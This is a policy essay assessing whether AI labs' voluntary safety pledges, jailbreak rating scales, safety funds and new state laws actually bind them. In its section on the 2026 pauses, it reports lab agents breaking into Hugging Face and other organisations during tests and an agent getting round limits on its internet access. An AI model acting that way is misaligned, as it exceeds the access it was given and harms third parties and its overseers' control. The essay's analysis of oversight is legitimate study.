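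Amazon and Anthropic had both signed an agreement that covers jailbreaks. The argument still reached the White House, whether or not they used the Forum's channel. The two companies and the government also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Transformer cites a Politico report that Anthropic and the White House began drawing up common benchmarks for measuring severity. When Fable returned in July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it had been developing with industry partners and government feedback.

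Later in 2026 the Forum released its own scale, announced in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The two scales measure almost the same things.

| Forum's category | Anthropic's category | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | How many kinds of attack or target it works for |
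| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | How little skill and effort an attack then needs |
| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique |

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents "strikingly similar", though the site could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's. The Forum's announcement does not mention the dispute. In it, Anthropic thanks security experts across the member companies for putting the framework together, and Amazon says it also contributed. The Forum's scale is probably a response to the June dispute, developed from Anthropic's draft, but the evidence is limited to the timing and the similarity between the two scales.

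The Forum's scale scores a jailbreak from zero to three in each of four categories. Two cover how serious the jailbreak is, and two cover how likely attackers are to find and use it. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most because it limits how high or low the final rating can go. A jailbreak that makes a model knock a website offline may score zero for capability gain, since criminals already sell that service.

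Both scales therefore use a baseline that changes as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time would have been severe, because no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

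The baseline helps engineers decide what to fix first, but it poses a problem for anyone worried about the whole industry. If every lab releases a model that can find dangerous flaws, a jailbreak that unlocks this ability in any one of them will score lower, even though attackers as a group have become more capable. The Forum does warn that a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless. A safety advocate might still prefer a scale with a fixed reference point, but the labs were the first to choose between the two.

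A shared scale might have narrowed the argument over Fable to whether other available tools could have found the same software flaws. It would not have settled whether to withdraw the model, because a rating does not oblige a company to act. If officials began to rely on the scale, whoever set its baseline would have some influence over when a government acts against a member's product.

Outsiders may comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum has promised to review their comments "in consultation with our members" and to include the relevant ones in an updated version. It also plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. The comment period is more open than the information-sharing agreement, but the Forum and its members will decide which comments are relevant. A change that a member had opposed would be good evidence of outside influence, but outsiders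 could recognise one only if the Forum published the comments and its reasons.

### Money for awkward research

The AI Safety Fund, a pool of about $12 million for research, is the best evidence that the Forum can act independently of its members. The Forum's four founding companies set it up in late 2023 with outside donors: Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create Skype. At first the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund independently of the members, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work such as tests of dangerous biological capabilities and ways to identify deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

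Through one grant, the labs helped pay for evidence that other people can use against them. The grant went to SecureBio, a research group that built the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions, with original micrographs and photographs, about solving practical problems in laboratory work on viruses. A high score suggests that a model could help someone who is stuck on a dangerous experiment, and the developer may then have to add safeguards or delay a release. SecureBio has made the questions available to regulators and academics as well as to the labs' safety teams, so a company cannot easily keep a high score to itself.

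The strength of this example depends on who chose to fund SecureBio. It seems to have received its money while Meridian still ran the fund. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund's management. That November the Forum awarded a second round of more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, for research on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Nothing suggests that the members engineered the change in management, but the Forum now picks the researchers, and it answers to a board of the companies whose models they may study.

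After the two rounds, less than $3 million remains. The Forum will spend it on narrowly scoped projects that address "urgent bottlenecks", according to its *AI Safety Fund* page. Narrow projects can still produce results that count against a member's models. If several grantees chosen since the takeover publish such results, the case that the fund is independent will be stronger than it is with SecureBio's test alone. The outside donors could also help by making any new money conditional on an independent administrator. They have no vote in the Forum, but they can refuse to give again, which would attract more attention than a complaint from a group that had never been involved.

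### What seats did for civil society at the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI shows that outsiders can have seats without having control. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the companies that started it in 2016 to discuss the effects of AI and develop good practice. Unlike the Forum, it admitted non-profit groups as members and gave people from outside the companies seats on its board. It also covered a wider range of subjects, including fairness, privacy and work. The Forum's founders praised the Partnership in 2023 and said they wanted to support such efforts, but did not copy its structure.

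Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It complained that civil society's role there was shrinking, and said it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Their policy positions had also diverged, because Access Now increasingly wanted outright bans on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance.

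This account comes from one dissatisfied member, and other non-profit groups stayed. Any organization that must find common ground with the companies selling the technology will probably frustrate a group that wants a ban. But the group's complaint about the companies' attitude is serious because it concerns their conduct and not just policy. Non-profit groups could attend the meetings and help write the guidance, but the companies remained free to disregard it.

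The advisory board that the Forum promised would have given outsiders even less power than the Partnership did, since the Partnership at least gave them seats on its governing board. To give safety advocates leverage, advisers would need some power that the members could not withdraw, such as access to what the companies share with each other and the right to publish objections. Even without such powers, Access Now could draw attention to its reasons by resigning from the Partnership, which the Forum's critics cannot do because they are not members.

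## What the pledges required and whether the companies kept them

The Frontier Model Forum cannot make its members follow its guidance, but these companies have also made public promises to governments. The second test is whether they kept these promises when doing so went against their interests. The answer depends on what the companies did both before and after they signed.

### The eight White House commitments

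On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In that document, red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do, and weights are a model's trained parameters.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | What limits the promise |
|---|---|---|
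| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and self-copying | Covers major public releases; sets no amount of testing and no duty to hold back a model that does badly |
| 2. Information sharing | "Work toward" sharing information about risks with companies and governments, and set up or join a forum | Joining a forum is the only definite act |
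| 3. Security of weights | Restrict access to staff who need it, store weights securely and look for insider threats | Covers only unreleased weights |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Reward people who report unsafe behaviour, or add AI to an existing reward scheme | Sets no duty to fix the flaws |
| 5. Marking AI content | Watermark audio and images or record their origin, and offer a tool to check them | Leaves out text |
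| 6. Public reports | Publish capabilities, limitations and safety tests for significant new models | Companies may withhold results that they think it irresponsible to publish |
| 7. Research on social risks | "Commit generally" to empowering safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children | Gives no measure of any of these |
| 8. Social benefit | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and educate workers and citizens | Sets no amount of money or effort |

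Some signatories were already doing part of what they pledged. OpenAI had asked more than 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The fourth commitment mentions companies' "existing bug bounty programs". Under the third, they agreed to guard unreleased weights like their most valuable trade secrets, which any company would want to do with a model that was expensive to train. Four of the seven also met the one specific requirement in the second commitment by founding the Frontier Model Forum.

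The promises on watermarks, insider threats and the results of dangerous-capability tests probably went furthest beyond normal business practice. Keeping them costs money or risks embarrassment, and wins few customers.

The text names no auditor, no penalty and no date for reporting progress. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the signing that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect.

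### Which models the commitments cover

Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The companies therefore promised no red-teaming or public reports for models already on the market when they signed.

The word "current" could refer to July 2023 or to the day a model is released. Suppose a company released a model in 2024 that was stronger than GPT-4 but weaker than a rival's newest model. The company would have had to publish a safety report under the first reading but not under the second. Under the second reading, a lab that always stayed in second place could release any model without publishing a report.

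*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the White House later changed this clause. A second group of companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. The original clause would have required almost nothing of a company like Cohere, whose models trailed the leaders', but the new one applied to each advance Cohere made. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

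Even the revised clause doesn't cover models weaker than the company's best, so a lab could fully test its flagship and then publish the weights of a smaller model without testing it. The clauses on red-teaming and public reports apply to public releases, so a lab could also use a much stronger model internally without telling anyone.

### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues also carried out the fullest check on compliance. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the official text, and scored all 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own public documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Press reports and leaks did not count.

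Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. They blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments, which makes it hard to decide, for example, whether a company is "advancing privacy". They generally gave credit for a constructive step even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

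The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Apple came last with 13. Average scores varied even more widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI content | 92% | Eight companies made no audio or image models and got full marks anyway |
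| Public reports | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on social risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 belonged to a forum; two had an arrangement to share with the US government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI tested for every risk on the list |
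| Social benefit | 35% | None did enough to help citizens understand the technology |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of weights | 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The paper's abstract gives 17 per cent for the security of model weights instead of 23. Palantir's score, which is zero in the text but full marks in the table, would account for the gap.

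The commitment on public reports asks companies to describe their models' capabilities and publish safety evaluations. Every company described its model's capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell the product, but fewer than a third published safety evaluations.

Information sharing with governments has improved since then, but the pledge may have had little to do with it. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Google and Microsoft had promised to work toward this almost three years earlier. But xAI had never signed the 2023 commitments, so something other than the pledge probably led all three to agree.

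The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 for the other ten companies. The Forum may have helped its members comply, and it has published reports partly for that purpose. But the six are also the largest or best-funded model developers, and all of them signed in the first round. The only other company in that round, Inflection, scored 37 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better from the start.

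That would make the commitments look like a description of what incumbents already did, which is half of what the second test counts as entrenchment. The other half is that other companies have to copy the incumbents, and none did. Adobe, Cohere and Stability AI signed the same text, scored less than 45 per cent and faced no penalty. The study contains no evidence that the pledge raised their costs.

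Companies also judged their own compliance generously. Meta cited public material about its models as evidence that it had kept the promise on information sharing. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by keeping a web page that lists what it has done about each of its commitments. The page gives critics specific claims to check, although it does not prove that Anthropic complied.

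### How much silence affects the scores

In the study, a company scores zero on an indicator if it publishes nothing about it or if what it publishes falls short. But except in the sixth commitment, the companies mostly promised to act, not to prove publicly that they had. A low score can therefore mean that a company broke its promise or only that it did not disclose what it did.

A hypothetical company that meets 15 of the 30 indicators, publishes weak evidence on six and says nothing about the other nine would score 15 out of 30, or 50 per cent, in the study. If the nine indicators it says nothing about were excluded, it would score 15 out of 21, or 71 per cent. If it had done all nine things without mentioning them, its true score would be 24 out of 30, or 80 per cent.

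Excluding indicators on which a company published nothing would be worse than counting them as failures, because it would reward companies for publishing less. The invented company could delete its six weak documents and raise its score to 15 out of 15. Apple, which met only four indicators, would score four out of four if it had published nothing on the other 26. OpenAI would also get a perfect score if it had published nothing on the five it missed, so the two companies would tie.

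Companies have the best excuse for silence on security, since describing how a lab guards its model weights could help someone steal them. On the study's own figures, dropping the three indicators on weights raises the average for all companies from 53 to 57 per cent. But eight companies also wrongly got full marks for watermarking audio and images that they do not produce, and removing those points alone lowers the average to 50 per cent. Making both changes brings the average back to 53 per cent, so the low average does not depend on either problem.

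The sixth commitment is the fairest measure because it was a promise to publish, so companies that published nothing did not meet it, if it applied to them. The study scored each company's flagship model, but the commitments covered only sufficiently powerful models, so a company with a weaker flagship had not promised a report on it. This defense is far more plausible for smaller developers than for the leading labs.

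None of these scores measures whether the pledge changed a company's behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report, perhaps six months later, what they did for each commitment and how that differs from what they would have done anyway. A company could still exaggerate, but it would have to make a claim that its employees could contradict.

### The promise in Seoul to stop

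At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed pledges at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

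Unlike the White House pledge, the Seoul pledge requires each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how it will keep its models below them. If no safeguard can do that, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. Each company also had to publish a safety framework containing these rules by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Suppose a lab decides that none of its models may enable a novice to make a known pathogen. Its tests suggest that a new model could do so, and it trains the model to refuse such requests. If outside testers keep getting past the refusals and nothing else works, the lab has promised not to release the model. It could lose a year's work and a large part of its revenue, so the promise is serious as written.

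But the lab itself chooses the threshold, designs the test and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Governments and outside experts may advise it, but they have no veto. If the lab raises the threshold a month before a release, the release still complies with its framework.

The Seoul pledge had its clearest effect on whether companies published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the summit, so they promised to do what they had already done. At least seven other original signatories followed by the deadline, counting a draft from xAI. Naver published in 2024, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in the first half of February 2025. Those six companies, on two continents, published within about ten days of each other, which is hard to explain unless the deadline prompted them.

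This is better evidence that a pledge changed companies' conduct than anything in the White House scores. But a framework is easy to publish, and a company can write one that never requires it to stop. About a third of the original signatories also seem to have missed the deadline without consequence.

There was already reason to doubt such promises. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let their models be tested before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's institute that access. Most leading labs later cooperated, until Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026.

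The latest broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from AI. A panel of outside experts graded nine companies. The best grade for safety frameworks was a B-, and two companies got an F. On existential safety, which concerns preparation for the most severe failures, the best grade was a D+, and six companies failed.

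Overall, Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI and Mistral failed, although both had signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that was not an original signatory, also failed. The grades reflect a panel's opinion of governance, disclosure and planning, and do not test compliance with a particular pledge. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they do not certify how safely any model performs in use. Still, the grades suggest that signing a pledge is a poor guide to how careful a company is.

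### Anthropic drops a promise, and then the labs pause

Anthropic made one of the clearest promises to stop. Its safety framework, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. A revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this promise. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

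The argument for the change is that if a careful lab stops alone, less careful labs take the lead. This is a serious argument, but it was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway. By 2026 the company had far more revenue to lose from a pause. A promise fails the second test if the company drops it when keeping it becomes expensive, even if the company has sincerely changed its mind.

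The index's expert panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The panel called this "moving the goalposts".

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic also broke the promise it made in Seoul. The Seoul text makes no exception for a lab whose competitors are close behind, so a lab would break the promise if it built a model above its own threshold for that reason, but not if it rewrote the threshold first. The revision therefore shows how a signatory can avoid the most demanding promise in any of these pledges without openly violating it.

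Six months later the labs began to pause anyway. The dates in the table are when the companies announced each decision or the press reported it.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework |
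| 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training aimed at deploying its latest models | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and some riskier training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training and most other work with its most capable models | An agent had got round limits on its internet access |
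| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests had found problems with its behaviour |

By pausing, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up training time when a few weeks matter competitively, a bigger sacrifice than most of the White House commitments required. But the discovery that their models had broken into other people's computers explains the pauses better than the pledges do. The labs had been under the White House commitments for three years and the Seoul commitments for two, and they stopped within weeks of that discovery. A company in that position has to worry about lawsuits, investigators and frightened customers, regardless of what it has pledged.

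In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in August it paused some of its work anyway, so it evidently did not need the promise in order to stop. But the August pause came after the damage was done. The promise was meant to work before an accident, when the only evidence of danger is a test result and a competitor is about to release something similar. It is still unclear whether any lab will stop on a warning alone, which is when a pledge would matter most.

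OpenAI's decision of 7 August comes closest to such a case. The company acted because a model might have crossed a threshold defined in its written framework. But OpenAI wrote that framework in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the framework was not a result of the pledge. The decision also came less than three weeks after OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers with its most dangerous cyber capabilities restricted. The release was consistent with the Seoul pledge if the restrictions were adequate, which OpenAI judged for itself.

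The pledges may have helped indirectly, because the Seoul deadline gave several companies a reason to write down their safety procedures. A lab that already has thresholds, testers and a written procedure can stop faster than one that has to invent them after a break-in. But the labs that paused in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, had frameworks before Seoul.

The pauses were also short. The newsletter writer Zvi noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. That was less than two months after the press reported the cancellation of GPT-6.1. The length of the pause does not establish whether OpenAI gave in to commercial pressure, because a short delay can be enough if the company used it to fix the fault.

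### The White House Accord

The break-ins also seem to have shaped the next pledge. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four steps. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
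- empower an internal team to check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports

The Accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments in that it covers training as well as release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which the older clauses on public releases would not have covered. A promise that models will not hack is also more definite than a promise to "work toward" something. If a signatory's model breaks into another company, observers will be able to tell that the controls failed without using a rubric of 30 indicators.

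In other respects the Accord asks for less than the Seoul commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord sets no threshold at which a company must stop and does not require anyone to publish test results. The controls have to be "robust", but each company decides what that means. The text also declares every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to the position Meta had taken against coordination.

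In June the president ordered a voluntary system under which officials would examine frontier models before release, which seemed to move the government towards closer supervision. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as apparently a step in the other direction. The signatories conceded, however, that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology develops.

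The auditor is the most promising but least specified part of the Accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. One company could hire a firm to check that its monitoring software is switched on, while another could hire researchers to test whether its model tries to escape. Both would have kept the promise, but nobody could compare the results. Each company also chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year.

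Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangement for independent assessments a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring them, but her question is fair. Companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts, but the law requires those auditors to be licensed and sets out what they must check. The Accord has no such requirements for AI assessors.

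The third step may have required nothing new of some signatories. Anthropic had promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, and OpenAI had said it would do the same. By December OpenAI was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators", according to Zvi's *AI #197*. The Accord is more likely to change the practices of signatories that had not already promised such access.

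For two months the Accord had no timetable. On 3 December, officials met the signatories, with SpaceX in place of xAI, and the White House announced dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee.

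These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had none. A company without an auditor in January will have missed a deadline it accepted in front of the government. But hiring an auditor costs a leading lab very little, so meeting the deadline will be a weak test. A stronger test would be whether a company delayed a profitable model to fix a serious fault that an auditor found. The Accord does not require the company or the auditor to tell the public if that happens.

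## Whether voluntary action delays laws or becomes law

Even a pledge that companies only partly keep can change what legislators do. Legislators might decide that a law is unnecessary because the companies are already acting, which under the third test entrenches the labs. Or they might make the companies' promises compulsory, which under the same test gives safety advocates leverage. By late 2026 there was some evidence of both in a European code, several American state laws, one important veto and a handful of federal bills.

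### The economics of forestalling

Economists studied how firms forestall laws through voluntary action long before AI companies made pledges. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled polluting firms and consumers who would like a law against pollution. Consumers have to organise before they can influence policy, and organising is expensive. The firms move first, and can voluntarily cut pollution by just enough that consumers no longer find it worthwhile to organise for a law.

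Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers and organising a campaign for it would cost them 4, leaving them with 6. If the firms first make cuts worth 7 to consumers, a campaign could add only 3 and would still cost 4, so the consumers do not campaign. They end up with 7 instead of 6, and the firms avoid the most expensive part of the law.

The public can therefore benefit when voluntary action forestalls a law. Maxwell and his colleagues identify conditions under which such action leaves everyone at least as well off, once the cost of influencing policy is included. They also found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater. This suggests that firms do more voluntarily when somebody is in a position to demand a law.

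The good result depends on the firms delivering what they offer. A factory that has installed a filter has already cut its pollution, but an AI pledge is mostly a promise about future conduct. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when keeping it became expensive. If consumers in the example thought the firms had only an even chance of keeping a promise worth 7, they should value it at 3.5 and campaign for the law. Consumers who trusted the firms too much would accept the promise instead and be worse off.

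The result also depends on who pays for the campaign. A few small groups do much of the lobbying for AI safety, though an accident could harm people in any country. Those groups might run out of money and give up, even if a law would benefit the public far more than the pledge.

### When a pledge costs more safety than it brings

A pledge can also work by persuading legislators that a law is unnecessary. In an invented example, a law would cost AI companies 100 and has a 60 per cent chance of passing. A pledge would cost them 20 and cut that chance to 30 per cent. Their expected cost is 60 without the pledge and 50 with it (20 for the pledge plus a 30 per cent chance of paying 100), so they pledge.

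The law would produce 10 units of safety. If it passes, it replaces the pledge, so the pledge's own contribution counts only if the law fails.

| | No pledge | Pledge worth 2 units | Pledge worth 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the law | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Expected cost to companies | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Safety expected from the law | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety expected from the pledge | 0 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
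| Total expected safety | 6 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

The companies save the same amount with either pledge, but the public loses from the weak one and gains from the strong one. The pledge must be worth about 4.3 units, or 43 per cent of the law's value, for the public to break even.

That figure falls when a law is unlikely anyway. If a law had a 20 per cent chance of passing and the pledge halved that chance, a pledge worth only 1.1 units would be enough. But the companies would then be spending 20 to save 10, so the aim of preventing a law would not explain why they pledged. A critic who says that a pledge was meant to stop a law should therefore be able to name a law that had a fair chance of passing.

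Governments sometimes ask for pledges because they cannot get a law passed. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models such agreements as weak tools that governments may use when political opposition rules out environmental taxes. The 2023 White House commitments fit this description fairly well, since Congress was not close to passing a law on frontier models.

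*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models activists who can boycott a firm. If there is no regulator, the possibility of self-regulation helps the activists and hurts the firm, because a boycott can force the firm to act. If there is a regulator, it helps the firm and hurts the activists. The firm regulates itself to prevent public rules, and the activists keep up their boycott to make those rules more likely. Self-regulation saves administrative costs in this model but also causes delay. The same AI pledge might therefore help safety advocates in Washington, where Congress is stuck, and hurt them in California, where the legislature is ready to act.

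### Whether voluntary action satisfies people

These models assume that voluntary action weakens demand for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this with experiments that measured how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped with the study of activists. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules.

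This worked even on activists and officials, who might be expected to see through a modest offer. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. If this holds for AI, a pledge that all the leading labs sign threatens legislation more than one that some refuse, and a company that stays out unintentionally helps safety advocates. The White House Accord, which Meta and xAI signed along with their main American rivals, comes closer to full participation than the Frontier Model Forum does.

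The experiments were about the environment, and they measured what people said they wanted rather than how legislators voted. Other experiments have found that public support for a law requiring a practice can rise when companies announce that they are adopting it, although the effect varies with people's politics. A company that restrains itself may convince people that the problem is real. This seems especially plausible for AI, because the labs' 2026 announcements often described something alarming that their own models had done.

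### How promises became duties

The first American AI pledge to become a duty did so in three months. In July 2023, several developers of the largest models promised at the White House to red-team them. In October, President Biden ordered developers of such models to report their training plans and red-teaming results to the government. But the duty rested on an executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025.

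Four later texts draw heavily on the companies' safety frameworks.

| Text | What leading companies already did | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Wrote safety frameworks, tested for dangerous capabilities and described their models | Reports to an EU office, outside evaluation in many cases, deadlines for reporting serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Published safety frameworks and reports on new models | Incident reports to the state, protection for whistleblowers, fines of up to $1 million |
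| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | The same | Incident reports within 72 hours, a new state office, fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations |
| Illinois's SB 315, passed 2026 | The same | Independent audits of whether a company follows its own framework |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a company can sign the voluntary European code to show how it will comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both. The maximum fine for a developer is 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

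Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups. It names four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Companies still write their own frameworks under the code, but they have to consider all four dangers, even if their managers find one far-fetched.

California's SB 53 gives a company more freedom. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a sufficiently large model must publish a framework and follow it. It must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The legislature wrote in the bill that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. It thus used the companies' voluntary action as part of its case for the law,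 not as a reason to delay it.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that an early law may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and publish the evidence for them. Officials can then check those claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

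Suppose a lab's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons, and the lab skips the test to meet a release date. Before 2026, a journalist who found out could embarrass the lab. Now California's attorney general can also sue it under SB 53. This is real leverage, but the maximum fine is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

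A lab can still rewrite its framework before breaking it, as it can under the Seoul commitments. SB 53 makes that a little harder by requiring the lab to publish and justify any important change within 30 days.

The New York law was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. Safety advocates had gained a minimum standard from SB 53 in California, but opponents of the stricter New York bill could use it as a credible alternative.

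### Law that absorbs company practice

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar process in American employment law. Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964 without saying in detail what employers had to do. Employers responded by writing equal-opportunity policies, appointing compliance officers and setting up grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these measures as the way to comply. Edelman shows in *Working Law* (2016) that over the following decades judges increasingly treated the measures as evidence that an employer was fair, often without asking whether they worked.

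In 1998 the Supreme Court made complaint procedures part of a defence employers can use in some harassment cases. An employer could therefore benefit from a procedure its workers were afraid to use. Edelman calls such law "endogenous" because its meaning comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

California reached the same result more directly by writing safety frameworks, which the companies had invented, into its statute from the start. The danger is that officials will check whether a lab has a framework with all the right headings and pay less attention to whether its models are safe.

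If a state can fine a company for breaking its own promises, the company has a reason to promise less in the document that the state enforces. An early sign of this is that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside the safety framework it had published since 2023. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as proof that a lab will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". A more charitable explanation is that a careful lawyer would always separate what a company must do from what it hopes to do, but the incentive to promise less exists either way.

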